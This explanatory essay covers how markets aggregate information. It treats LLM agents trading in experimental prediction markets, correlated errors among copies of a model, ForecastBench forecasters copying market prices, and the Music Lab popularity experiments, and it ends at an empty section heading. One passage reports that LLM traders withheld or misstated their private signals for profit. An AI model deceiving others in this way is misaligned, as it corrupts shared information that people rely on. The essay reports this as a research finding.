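A market price can fail to reflect what traders know even if nobody herds and trading costs nothing. Suppose two traders each hold a random bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a contract pays $1 if the bits differ. Whichever bit a trader holds, the other bit has a 50% chance of being different, so both traders value the contract at 50 cents. If the price starts there, neither has a reason to trade, and neither learns anything from the other's inaction. The price stays at 50 cents, although the two bits together would show whether the contract is worth $1 or nothing.

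One bit alone is no evidence about this contract, so neither trader has given a private signal too little weight. They would know the answer if they shared their bits, but they can't work it out from each other's valuations.

### Agreement without the answer

The example is a version of one by the economists John Geanakoplos and Heracles Polemarchakis. In *We Can't Disagree Forever* (1982), they studied two people who start with the same beliefs, receive different information and take turns stating the probability of some event. Each revises their estimate after hearing the other's. If each person's information can take only finitely many forms, the two always end up agreeing, but the probability they agree on may differ from the one they would have reached by sharing the information itself.

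Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis construct cases in which the two people repeat their conflicting probabilities for any chosen number of rounds and then suddenly agree. Each repetition is informative even though the probabilities don't change, because it rules out some information that would have made the speaker change their mind.

Almost any change to the starting probabilities removes a complete failure like the two-bit case. Suppose both traders know that the first trader's bit has a 60% chance of being a 1. The second trader then values the contract at 60 cents when holding a 0 and at 40 cents when holding a 1. The second trader's first trade therefore reveals which bit they hold, and the first trader can work out the answer. If the chance were 51%, the two valuations would be 51 and 49 cents, a difference that would be easy to miss in a real market.

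Ostrovsky (2012), in *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders*, identifies separable contracts as the ones that avoid this failure. A contract is non-separable if, for some set of starting probabilities, every trader would value it at the same price whatever signal they received, even though its true value was still uncertain. Otherwise, it is separable. A contract that pays $1 only if both bits are 1 is separable, because anyone holding a 0 knows it is worthless and will sell at any price above zero.

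Ostrovsky proves that the price of a separable contract converges to the value implied by everyone's pooled information. This holds in every equilibrium, even if traders hide what they know for a while to profit later. If the price settled while the value was still uncertain, at least one profit-maximizing trader could expect to gain by moving it and wouldn't pass up that opportunity forever. For any non-separable contract, there are starting probabilities at which the price can fail to converge to the pooled-information value.

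Whether a contract is separable depends on what each trader knows, as *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition* (2024) points out. If one of the two traders held both bits, the first contract would be separable too. The theorem also assumes that traders reason perfectly about one another, which language models may not do.

### Three traders and three signals

Language models have begun to trade with real money. In May 2026, the brokerage Robinhood announced that customers could connect their own AI agents to their accounts. In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, Galanis (2026) tested whether such agents can infer one another's information from a price. Three language models traded in each market, which had three yes-or-no signals, such as whether a company's sales in some country would exceed a million. Each signal was equally likely to be yes or no, and together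 the three determined whether the contract paid 1 or 0. The traders knew this rule and who had seen which signals.

They traded in a fixed order with an automated market maker. A trader who moves the price from p to q ends up with a profit, in pounds, of

$$100\ln\frac{q}{p}\ \text{ if the contract pays,}\qquad 100\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}\ \text{ if it does not}$$

A trader who considers only the current trade gets the highest expected profit by moving the price to their own probability, so each trade should reveal what the trader believes. Galanis used four structures, all with separable contracts:

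| Structure | Contract pays if | Actual signals | Correct price after traders 1, 2 and 3 | Median probability on the right outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | At least two are yes | Yes, yes, yes | 0.75, 1, 1 | Near 1 |
| Medium | All three are yes | Yes, yes, no | 0.25, 0.5, 0 | Near 1 |
| Hard | All three are yes | Yes, yes, yes | 0.25, 0.5, 1 | 0.73 |
| Very hard | Exactly two are yes | Yes, yes, yes | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |

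In the first three structures, each trader saw one signal. In the hard structure, trader 1 sees a yes and moves the price to 0.25, the chance that the other two signals are also yes. Trader 1 would have moved it to 0 after seeing a no, so trader 2 can infer the first signal and moves the price to 0.5. Trader 3 can then infer both earlier signals and moves it to 1.

In the very hard structure, each trader saw the other two traders' signals but not their own. Trader 1 sees two yeses, so the contract pays only if signal 1 is a no, and trader 1 should set the price to 0.5. The others can infer from this price that signals 2 and 3 are not both no, since trader 1 would then have set it to 0. Trader 2 also sees two yeses and leaves the price at 0.5. If signal 3 had been a no, trader 2 would have known that signal 2 was a yes and moved the price to the contract's value, 0 or 1. Trader 3 should therefore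 conclude from the unchanged price that signal 3 is a yes, so all three signals are yes and the contract is worthless.

An unchanged price is informative here because trader 2 would have moved it after seeing a different signal. In the two-bit example, the price would have stayed the same either way.

Galanis ran 1,772 of these markets in January 2026 with eight models, including GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. Eight of the twelve teams of traders consisted of copies of a single model. The medians in the table hide some markets in which the price ended near certainty on the wrong outcome. Across all the markets, the average Brier score was 0.266, slightly worse than the 0.25 that a price fixed at 0.5 would score.

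Even the median of 0.73 in the hard structure overstates how well the models reasoned. Teams of the weakest models pushed the price to about 0.75 in both structures, though the contract was worth 1 in the hard structure and 0 in the very hard one. The strongest teams tended to stay near 0.5 in both. Galanis notes that the weak teams' better results in the hard structure look like noisy trading rather than inference.

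Letting the traders post public comments had no detectable effect on accuracy, and neither did running six or nine rounds of trading instead of three. The experiment would probably have detected even a small effect of comments. Galanis points out that theory predicts both results, since perfectly rational traders would find the right price anyway. But that can't explain the results in the two harder structures, where the traders usually didn't find the right price. They could have found it in every market by truthfully sharing their signals.

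The traders had a financial reason to withhold their signals, because a signal is most valuable to a trader while the others lack it. Galanis had a language model judge the comments, and it classified more of them as withholding or misstating signals in the other three structures than in the easy one. The traders were more open in rounds 3, 6 and 9, the rounds in which markets of different lengths ended. They were more open in round 6 even in markets they knew would last nine rounds. The first two traders were hardly more open at their own last trade, when honesty could no longer reduce their profits, so they don't seem to have been following a consistent plan.

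### From confident errors to hedging

In April 2026, Galanis ran another 576 markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were much more capable. The share of markets that ended within 0.1 of the correct value rose from 69% to 81% in the easy structure and from 69% to 100% in the medium one. In the hard structure it was 51%, compared with 44% for the four most capable January teams. In the very hard structure it didn't rise:

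| Final price in the very hard structure | All January teams | Four most capable January teams | April teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 0.1 of the correct value | 18.7% | 22.2% | 16.7% |
| Within 0.1 of 0.5 | 37.6% | 56.2% | 66.0% |
| Within 0.1 of the wrong value | 30.3% | 9.0% | 10.4% |
| Elsewhere | 13.4% | 12.6% | 6.9% |

The better models mostly replaced confident errors with prices near 0.5, which don't indicate which outcome is right. These prices are still an improvement for anyone who relies on them, since a confident error has a Brier score close to 1, about four times that of a price at 0.5.

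Staying near 0.5 may be partly a sensible response to unreliable teammates. Trader 3 sees two yeses, so the contract pays if signal 3 is a no. In that case, trader 2 should have moved the price to 1. Suppose there is only a probability r that trader 2 would have worked this out, and that trader 2 would otherwise have left the price at 0.5. When trader 3 sees an unchanged price, the contract's expected value is

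$$\frac{1-r}{2-r}$$

If r is 1, the right price is 0, as in the theory. If r is ½, it is 0.33, and if r is ⅓, it is 0.4, which Galanis would count as hedging. A trader who can solve the puzzle therefore shouldn't fully trust the solution unless the others can solve it too. We can't tell from prices alone whether trader 3 missed the inference or doubted trader 2.

People have similar difficulties. In the experiments Galanis cites, most people reason no more than two steps about what others know or will do. The very hard structure is based on a well-known logic puzzle about people who can see everyone's hat but their own. The January models described the puzzle fairly accurately when Galanis asked about it separately, but none of their comments in the markets showed that they recognized it. More recent models may do better than those from April.

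Models trade more effectively when they don't have to infer what others know. In the simulated market of *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), language-model traders recognized when the price differed from the asset's fundamental value and pushed it back toward that value. Agreement among them sped up this correction when their shared information was accurate. But if they share a mistake, their agreement can make the price wrong.

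### Ten copies of one model

Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, studied shared mistakes in markets with ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. Each question had one right and one wrong answer and came from TruthfulQA, a test designed to elicit common misconceptions. In each of three rounds, every trader saw the current price, chose an answer and stated its confidence. It bet only if its confidence was higher than that answer's price.

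Unlike Galanis's traders, these copies had no private signals. They all had the same training and read the same question, and differed only because language models generate text partly at random. The market could at most average out that randomness.

Begin and colleagues found an error correlation of 0.70, which makes ten copies equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market was right 67.6% of the time and a single copy working alone 70.2%, a difference well within the margin of error. If nine forecasters of that accuracy had made independent errors, their majority would have been right about 90% of the time. Adding copies didn't help. Markets with 5, 10, 20 and 40 copies were right between 66% and 70% of the time, and their effective number of independent forecasters stayed between 1.4 and 1.5.

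Copies of a model can have highly correlated errors without seeing one another's answers. Let p be the probability that one copy answers a given question correctly, which varies from question to question. If the copies answer independently, the correlation between their errors across questions is

$$\rho=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{\bar p\,(1-\bar p)}$$

where p̄ is the average of p. Suppose that a model is right 95% of the time on seven questions out of ten and 10% of the time on the other three. One copy is then right 69.5% of the time and the correlation is 0.72. As with Dietrich and Spiekermann's easy and hard problems, the majority of a very large number of copies is right only on the easy questions, or 70% of the time. These figures are close to what Begin and colleagues found, though nobody in this example has seen a price.

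Their own data also suggest that most of the correlation existed before trading began. They measured the same model's errors in separate runs and in several kinds of market:

| Setting | Error correlation |
|---|---|
| Separate runs without a market | 0.59 and 0.65 |
| Markets in which every trader tried to be right | 0.60 to 0.68 |
| Markets that mostly also contained saboteurs (honest traders only) | 0.70 |

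Seeing the price therefore added at most about 0.1, and perhaps nothing. The traders also usually reported 90% to 100% confidence regardless of their actual accuracy, which suggests that the price had little influence on them. On the present evidence, the low effective number comes mainly from the traders' shared make-up and only slightly from herding.

### What preference training does

Begin and colleagues attribute much of the correlation to one stage of training. After a model learns to predict text, developers usually fine-tune it on examples of good answers. Many then use preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of answers where people or another model preferred one over the other. A common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

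To isolate its effect, Begin and colleagues compared published versions of the same models from before and after DPO:

| Model | Correlation before DPO | Correlation after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Princeton's Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.18 | 0.64 | 54% | 59% |
| Tulu 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.56 | 0.80 | 64% | 67% |
| Tulu 3, 70 billion parameters | 0.47 | 0.75 | 68% | 78% |

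The Princeton result is the least reliable of these because the earlier version was right only 54% of the time, which is close to chance, so its errors were nearly random. The Tulu versions were clearly better than chance, and their correlations still rose by 0.24 and 0.28.

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) explains why this training makes answers less varied. Suppose that a model initially gives two answers equal probability, and that a share s of people prefer the first. In the ideal case, training changes the odds on the first answer to

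$$\left(\frac{s}{1-s}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where β controls how closely the model keeps to its earlier behavior. Developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. If 60% of people prefer the first answer and β is 0.1, the odds become 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1. A 60% majority thus leads the model to give the same answer 98% of the time. Two copies will then nearly always agree, and their errors will be highly correlated.

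This doesn't have to make the aggregate worse. If training concentrates a model on the answer it already gave most often, one copy now gives the answer that previously required a majority vote of many copies. The larger Tulu model became 10 percentage points more accurate as its copies became more alike. But the ensemble loses most of the benefit of asking more than once.

Other research also points to preference training, rather than fine-tuning in general, as a cause of reduced output diversity. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) cites a study in which diversity fell most steeply during direct preference optimization (DPO). *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that fine-tuning on example answers can make a model's output more or less varied, depending on the model and the data.

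Temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, also had a large effect. When Begin and colleagues raised it from 0.3 to 1.0, the correlation fell from 0.85 to 0.54. They describe temperature as a contributor and not the main cause, but this change is at least as large as those in the Tulu models. Raising the temperature has limited benefits because it makes each copy's answers noisier without giving it new information, and at 1.5 accuracy fell to 62%.

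### Mixing models and roles

If copies of a model share errors because they share training, different models should share fewer. Begin and colleagues compared separate runs of four small models from different developers. The average error correlation was 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between different models. At a correlation of 0.40, ten forecasters are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more cannot raise that number above 2.5.

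Reaching 2.2 would take ten different models. By the same formula, five copies of Llama and five of Alibaba's Qwen would be worth only about 1.9, compared with 1.6 for ten copies of Llama. Mixing models can also cause problems in markets where the price depends on the traders' forecasts. In *Machine Spirits*, Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026) found that price bubbles sometimes formed in mixed markets even when only a minority of the models produced bubbles on their own.

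Begin and colleagues also gave ten copies of Llama different roles, such as skeptic or subject expert. The correlation fell from 0.60 to 0.44, about the drop expected from using different models. The market was right 73% of the time with roles and 70% without them, a difference that could easily be chance. A role may change which mistakes a copy makes, but it can't supply facts the model never learned.

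All of these models were small by current standards, and questions about popular misconceptions are especially likely to produce shared errors. But the correlations also appear on numerical estimation questions, where *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports values of about 0.9 between answers from the same small model and 0.6 between answers from different ones. Greater capability doesn't seem to solve the problem either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more highly correlated among more accurate models and among models from the same developer.

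Larger models also make similar errors when they forecast real events. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 over 568 questions. Some of that correlation comes from the events rather than the models. For example, two forecasters who both give a fair coin a 50% chance of heads will have identical errors after every toss, though neither has made a mistake.

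## ForecastBench: forecasters who are handed the market price

People and models can use a market's price without trading, by reading it before they answer, as Estimize users once read the consensus.

ForecastBench, a public test of how well language models predict real events, gives many of its forecasters a market price. Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *ForecastBench* with 1,000 questions about events that hadn't happened yet, so no model could have learned the answers in training. They also put 200 of the questions to members of the public and to superforecasters. The benchmark now releases 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks. Half are dataset questions, such as whether an inflation rate will rise, and half are market questions from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative.

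For each market question, the organizers record the market's price (or the crowd's forecast, on sites without trading) about ten days before forecasts are due. Models in the tournament ranking can see this number in their prompts. The superforecasters also saw such a number when they answered in July 2024, and one of them wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." A separate baseline ranking covers models without the price or any outside tools.

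*How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported that several models were simply copying the market price. GPT-4.5 had the best score on market questions, ahead of several newer models. Its forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the supplied prices and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. The median difference was half a percentage point.

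Copying the market price also hid how fast models were improving. On market questions, the best models' Brier scores improved by 0.015 a year in the tournament ranking and by 0.036 a year in the baseline ranking, where the models had no price to copy.

### Parity with superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, combined several models with a news search and was the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. The institute, which runs the benchmark, described the overall result as parity rather than a win for AI because the difference between Cassi's system and the superforecasters could easily be chance (p = 0.41).

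Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* replied a week later. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the outcome, but its objections are reasonable. The human forecasts were two years old, and the superforecasters had worked largely alone, with little chance to update. The institute also hadn't examined whether the top systems were copying prices. Good Judgment cites a Financial Times test in which an AI system matched the market in predicting US interest-rate decisions. The system's explanation of one forecast included the statement that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers."

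The institute had already acknowledged that the human forecasts were old and promised a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. The results don't appear to have come out by early December. In mid-November, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) still cited the July announcement for ForecastBench.

Metaculus compared bots with fresh human forecasts in summer 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, which is no evidence of a real difference (p = 0.935). The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. An outdated human sample is therefore unlikely to be the whole reason for the parity on ForecastBench. But the Metaculus and ForecastBench comparisons both measure accuracy, and neither shows how much a forecaster would add to a market price.

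### What a pure copier scores

A simple way to measure what a forecaster adds is to subtract the price's squared error from the forecaster's squared error on each question. Someone who submits the price unchanged scores exactly zero, and a negative average means that the forecaster improved on the price. If the forecast is f, the price is m and the event's true chance is q, the expected difference is

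$$(f-q)^2-(m-q)^2$$

Suppose the price is 70% and a forecaster says 80%. The forecaster improves the expected Brier score by 0.006 if the true chance is 78%, and worsens it by the same amount if the true chance is 72%. Moving away from the price helps only if the true chance lies beyond the midpoint between the price and the forecast, which here is 75%. Nobody knows the true chance of a single event, but the average over many questions shows whether a forecaster's departures from the price tend to help.

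ForecastBench already makes this subtraction for market questions in its tournament ranking, although it uses the price on the day forecasts are due instead of the older one in the prompt. It then converts the average difference, d, into an index:

$$100\left(1-\sqrt{C+d}\right)$$

C, the average Brier score of the due-date price, was 0.077 in August 2026. A higher index is better, and 100 is perfect.

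Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a forum post from that month, calculated what a pure copier would score. The supplied price is less accurate than the due-date price by about 0.0076, so copying it gives an index of 70.9:

| Forecaster | Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| The benchmark's own models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| The supplied price, unchanged | 70.9 |
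| The due-date price, unchanged | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

The first two rows are medians from 30 runs in which the organizers gave the same models the same questions with and without the market price. Without the price, the models did little better than someone who always answers 50%, but with it they looked fairly skilled. Converted back to Brier scores, their error fell from about 0.235 to 0.102 when they were given the price. Submitting the price unchanged would have reduced it to about 0.085, so the models' changes to the price made their forecasts worse.

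Dominus also tested 527 forecasters, nearly all of them AI systems, against the market. With so many tests, a few forecasters will seem to beat it by luck, so Dominus used a standard correction that limits the expected share of false findings to 5%. After correction, 442 were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better.

About 90 of the 527 weren't clearly worse than the market. If none of these had a real advantage, about two would still seem to beat the market on uncorrected tests, and two did: Cassi (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017). Dominus argues that these two results don't need the correction because other people had singled out both forecasters before the analysis. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, who had been the benchmark's human standard since 2024. It is less convincing for Cassi, which the institute had singled out because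 it scored well on many of the same questions.

The test is also stricter than Dominus suggests in describing the 442 as worse than the price they saw. It compares them with the due-date price, which was not in anyone's prompt, so a forecaster who copied the supplied price on thousands of questions could come out significantly worse than the market. The copier's index of 70.9 is a fairer comparison, and 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries scored no higher than that.

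Scoring above 70.9 doesn't prove that a forecaster knew something the market didn't, either, because a system that looked up the price on the due date and copied it would score 72.3. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* raised this possibility in April.

### Why resemblance does not prove copying

The forecasts of 77 entries correlated with the market price at more than 0.95. Dominus warns that the correlation doesn't show how they arrived at their numbers. A system might copy the supplied price, look up a newer one, or read the same news as the traders and reach a similar conclusion. Half of the market questions had prices within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, where any competent forecaster will usually be close to the price. GPT-4.5's exact matches are better evidence of copying than its correlation, because independent reasoning would seldom produce the same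 number.

Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, reports that three high-ranking systems, Cassi, Grok 4.20 and Foresight-32B, include the market price in their prompts. Murphy compared several systems with a baseline that submits the market price as its forecast and uses no language model. On market questions, Grok and Foresight scored slightly below the baseline and Murphy's own system scored 2.3 index points above it, but none of these differences was statistically significant. With at most 200 market questions per system, the comparison could easily have missed a small improvement.

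### When a less accurate forecast adds more

A forecaster who does worse than the price can still have information that the price lacks. To see when, suppose an aggregator gives a weight of w to the forecast and 1 − w to the price. Let B_f and B_m be their Brier scores, and let D be the average squared difference between them. The Brier score of the combination is

$$(1-w)B_m+wB_f-w(1-w)D$$

This is the same split between individual error and diversity that explained the Estimize results. The best weight for the forecast is

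$$w=\frac12-\frac{B_f-B_m}{2D}$$

so the forecast deserves some weight whenever B_f − B_m is less than D. In other words, a forecaster can be less accurate than the price and still improve it, provided that they disagree with it enough.

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater in which several language-model agents search the news and forecast separately, and another agent then investigates their disagreements. On 1,610 questions from busy prediction markets about politics, economics and technology, the system had a Brier score of 0.126, worse than the market price's 0.111. But the best weighted combination of the two gave the system 33% of the weight and scored 0.106, better than either alone.

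By the formula, these figures imply that D was about 0.045, so the system typically differed from the price by about 21 percentage points. GPT-4.5's forecasts were much closer to the price. If a forecaster were exactly as accurate as the price and always half a percentage point away from it, the best combination of the two would improve the Brier score by less than 0.00001. Such a forecaster would be more accurate than Alur and colleagues' system but almost useless to anyone who already had the price.

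The 33% has a 95% confidence interval from 12% to 47%. The true uncertainty may be larger, because the 1,610 questions came from only 322 markets, each of which Alur and colleagues used on five dates.

On 76 market questions from ForecastBench, the weights were reversed. The system scored 0.075 and the price 0.097, and the best combination gave the system 87% of the weight. Adding the price slightly worsened the score on questions that Alur and colleagues hadn't used to set the weights. The system apparently had the price in its prompt, so its forecasts already used that information. When Alur and colleagues withheld the price, the system's score worsened to 0.085.

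Their experiments on these questions also show why access to news matters:

| Forecast | Brier score without the price | Brier score with the price |
|---|---|---|
| Language model without search | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| Language model with search | 0.085 | 0.075 |
| Price alone | | 0.096 |

A model that couldn't search did worse than the market price even when it was shown the price, as did the benchmark's own models, but a model that could search did better than the price. Because these tests used past events, some searches may have returned articles written after the forecast date. Alur and colleagues estimate that this happened in under 2% of search results, and the score hardly changed when they removed every result that looked suspicious.

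### Treating the price as a prior

How a model uses the market price may depend on the prompt. The prompt can list the price with the other background information, or it can present the price as a prior (a starting probability) and ask the model how far the evidence should move it. *Forecasting Future Language* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) calls the second approach market-conditioned prompting.

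They tested it on 856 contracts from Kalshi, an American prediction market, that paid out if a company used a particular word in its next earnings call. A week before each call, GPT-5.1 received the transcript of the company's previous call and up to 100 news items:

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Model without the price | 0.199 |
| Model with the price as background information | 0.167 |
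| Model with the price as a prior | 0.147 |
| Price alone | 0.140 |
| 70% price and 30% model with the price as a prior | 0.139 |

Changing the instructions improved the model's score by 0.020, but the model was still less accurate than the price. The final combination beat the price by only 0.001. Kim and colleagues give no confidence interval for that difference, and the contracts covered 70 earnings calls, so it could be due to chance.

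The model probably did worse than the price partly because it counted evidence the traders had already used. Suppose the previous transcript doubles the odds that a company will mention a word. Traders read it and raise the price from 43% (odds of 3 to 4) to 60% (3 to 2). If a model then starts from 60% and doubles the odds again, it gets 75%, although it has no information the traders lacked. Starting from the price works only if the model adjusts for evidence the traders have missed, and they are unlikely to have missed a public transcript. Keeping 70% of the weight on the price limits this error.

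The model did best against the market price when that price was closest to 50%. Kim and colleagues looked at the 70 contracts where the model and the price fell on opposite sides of 50%. The model was closer to the outcome on 22 of the 38 contracts priced between 50% and 70%, but on only 6 of the other 32. Dominus found a similar pattern on ForecastBench, where the average forecaster also did best against the market when the price was near 50%. An aggregator might therefore do better by giving a model more weight on uncertain questions than on nearly settled ones, though 22 out of 38 is weak evidence that the model was better than the price even on uncertain questions.

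### From models back to human crowds

In all these cases, information passes from human crowds to models. It can also pass the other way if people consult models before they forecast. Since GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini make similar errors, people who consult different models may still pick up the same mistake. Hiding the community prediction, as Metaculus does when a question opens, wouldn't prevent this.

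*The Oracle's Fingerprint* looked for such an effect in 179 Metaculus questions that were open before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. For each question, it compared the last community prediction before November 2022 with the first one after the start of February 2023, then tested whether the crowd had moved toward the three models' forecasts.

The crowd did tend to move in the models' direction, with a correlation of 0.20. But crowds usually get closer to the truth as news arrives, and the models' forecasts also tend to point toward the truth, so the two can move together without any influence. The study therefore estimated both effects at once:

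$$\text{shift}=a+b_1(\text{outcome}-\text{earlier prediction})+b_2(\text{models' forecast}-\text{earlier prediction})$$

The estimate of b₂ was 0.023, meaning the crowd moved 2.3% of the way toward the models beyond its movement toward the truth. If the models were 20 points away from the crowd, this would shift the crowd by about half a point. The effect wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.36), and the 95% confidence interval ran from −2.7% to 7.3%. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect this small, so it can't rule one out.

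It is even weaker evidence about forecasters today. The later community predictions came only about two months after ChatGPT's launch, and the study used models that didn't exist until long afterward. Metaculus forecasters also had good reason not to defer to these models. Across all 568 questions in the study, the community's Brier score was 0.084, better than the best model's 0.161. People who are less skilled, or who have access to better models, may rely on them more.

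A second test compared the topics on which people and models tended to overestimate probabilities. If people had absorbed the models' errors, the two patterns should have become more alike after the launch. Instead, the correlation between them fell from 0.87 to −0.28. With only five topics and about 60 post-launch questions, this change could easily be due to chance.

The earlier resemblance can't come from people copying the models, because ChatGPT hadn't been released yet. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* suggests that the models learned human biases from the text they trained on. Part of the resemblance may also come from scoring people and models against the same events, as with the correlation among the models' own errors.

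If models do repeat what people already believe, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, especially when they have been given the market price. Suppose the price is 70% and a model copies it. A trader who mistakes the model's answer for independent evidence as good as the market's would multiply the market's odds of 7 to 3 by another 7/3 and arrive at 84%. Buying on that belief would push the price up, and the next model's prompt would include the higher price.

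## The Music Lab: popularity counts among people and language models

When a model's answer moves a price that the next model reads, the next model receives the ensemble's own output as evidence. Download counts and bestseller lists create the same loop, since everyone who picks a popular song makes it look more popular to the next person. Prices and outcomes limit herding in a prediction market, but they don't here, because a popular song costs no more than an obscure one and no outcome ever shows that the crowd chose wrongly.

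### One set of songs, eight histories

A hit may owe its success to its quality or to early luck that later listeners amplified. Sales figures can't be used to tell which, because history happens only once. Salganik and Watts (2009), in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, imagine rerunning history several times from the day the first Harry Potter book came out. If the book sold well every time, its success would come from the book itself, but if it sold well only once, luck would have played a large part.

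Salganik, Dodds and Watts had already run a small version of this test, known as the Music Lab, in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). They recruited 14,341 people, mostly young Americans, to a website with 48 songs by unknown bands. Visitors could play any song, rate it and then download it for free. In each of two experiments, about 1,440 people entered an independent world, where they saw nothing about other people's choices. The rest entered one of eight influence worlds of about 700 people each, where they saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. The songs appeared in random order in the first experiment and with the most downloaded first in the second.

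A song's share of downloads in the independent world measures its appeal when people choose alone. The eight influence worlds had the same songs, started with no downloads and received randomly assigned visitors, so if a song did much better in one than in another, its quality can't be the reason.

Salganik and colleagues measured inequality within a world with the Gini coefficient. If mᵢ is song i's share of downloads and there are S songs, then

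$$G=\frac{1}{2S}\sum_{i=1}^{S}\sum_{j=1}^{S}|m_i-m_j|$$

Inequality is 0 when every song has the same share and close to 1 when one song gets every download. Unpredictability is the difference in a song's share between two worlds, averaged over all songs and all 28 pairs of worlds. Inequality can be high while unpredictability is zero, for example if the same song gets every download in every world.

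Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, list the results:

| Condition | Inequality | Unpredictability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, no counts | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Experiment 1, counts shown | 0.35 | 0.8 |
| Experiment 2, no counts | 0.20 | 0.4 |
| Experiment 2, songs ranked by count | 0.51 | 1.3 |

The figures for listeners who saw no download counts come from randomly splitting the independent world in half, and they are roughly what chance would produce with so few downloads. The average song has a 2.1% share of downloads, so a difference of 1.3 percentage points between worlds is large. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but a song in between could finish at almost any rank.

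The second experiment had a different mix of participants, 74% female compared with 36% in the first, so ranking the songs may not explain the whole increase. But Salganik and Watts later got similar results in a third experiment with 2,930 people whose backgrounds and tastes differed from those of the earlier participants.

### Whether popularity returns to appeal

The final counts don't show whether early luck was still growing or had begun to fade. Van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, split each world's downloads into an earlier and a later half. He then compared each half's ranking of the songs with their ranking in the independent world, and did the same for samples of people who had seen no counts:

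| Average rank correlation with appeal | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, counts shown | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Experiment 1, no counts | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Experiment 2, songs ranked by count | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Experiment 2, no counts | 0.83 | 0.75 |

The correlation rose in 15 of the 16 influence worlds. In the first experiment it ended almost as high as if nobody had seen the counts, but in the second it remained lower. Van de Rijt suggests that the counts helped raise the correlation. Nobody had time to play all 48 songs, so early visitors missed many of the best ones, while later visitors could use the counts to find songs that others had liked.

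A worse option keeps its share only if each new person chooses it with a probability at least equal to its share of earlier choices. In van de Rijt's example, 15% of people would choose option A on their own, but 95% of the first arrivals happen to choose it. If the next people settle halfway between their own preferences and the crowd's, only 55% of them choose A. That lowers A's share, so the people after them choose it even less often.

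A simple extension shows how long this takes. Suppose that people give a weight of w to popularity and the rest to their own preferences. Let q be the share A would have if everyone chose alone, and sₙ its share after n choices. Then

$$s_n-q\approx(s_m-q)\left(\frac{m}{n}\right)^{1-w}$$

If w is 0.5, an excess that A gained in the first 30 choices shrinks to 20% after 720 choices. If w is 0.9, 73% remains, and halving the excess takes a thousandfold increase in the number of choices. Any w below 1 eventually leads to correction, but strong herding can delay it well beyond the end of an experiment.

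Van de Rijt also tested much larger early advantages. He asked 5,068 people to choose between two options on seven questions, and showed them false starting counts in which the less appealing option had about 93% of the choices. The less appealing option lost its lead on all seven questions.

*Leading the Herd Astray* (Salganik and Watts, 2008) describes an experiment with 12,207 participants that inverted the Music Lab's download counts partway through, so that the least popular song appeared to be the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. Van de Rijt reanalyzed the 20 pairs of songs in which the swap had put the less appealing one ahead, and found that the better song gained ground in every pair. The two findings are compatible because a false lead can bring a song many extra downloads even as that lead shrinks.

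Correction depends on people being able to find the less popular option. In another version of van de Rijt's experiment, each person saw only what two randomly chosen predecessors had picked. If both had picked the same option, the computer recorded that option for the new person too. Let s be A's share so far and a the probability that someone who sees both options picks A. The next choice is then A with probability

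$$s^2+2s(1-s)a$$

The chance that the next person chooses A is at least s, A's share of earlier choices, only if a, the share of people who prefer A, is at least ½. On two of the seven questions, 54% and 55% of people chose the less appealing option, and it kept its lead. Even where people prefer the other option by 60% to 40%, A's lead shrinks slowly. If A has 93% of the earlier choices, the next choice is A 92% of the time, because most people never see the alternative.

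### Thirteen models and 168,480 agents

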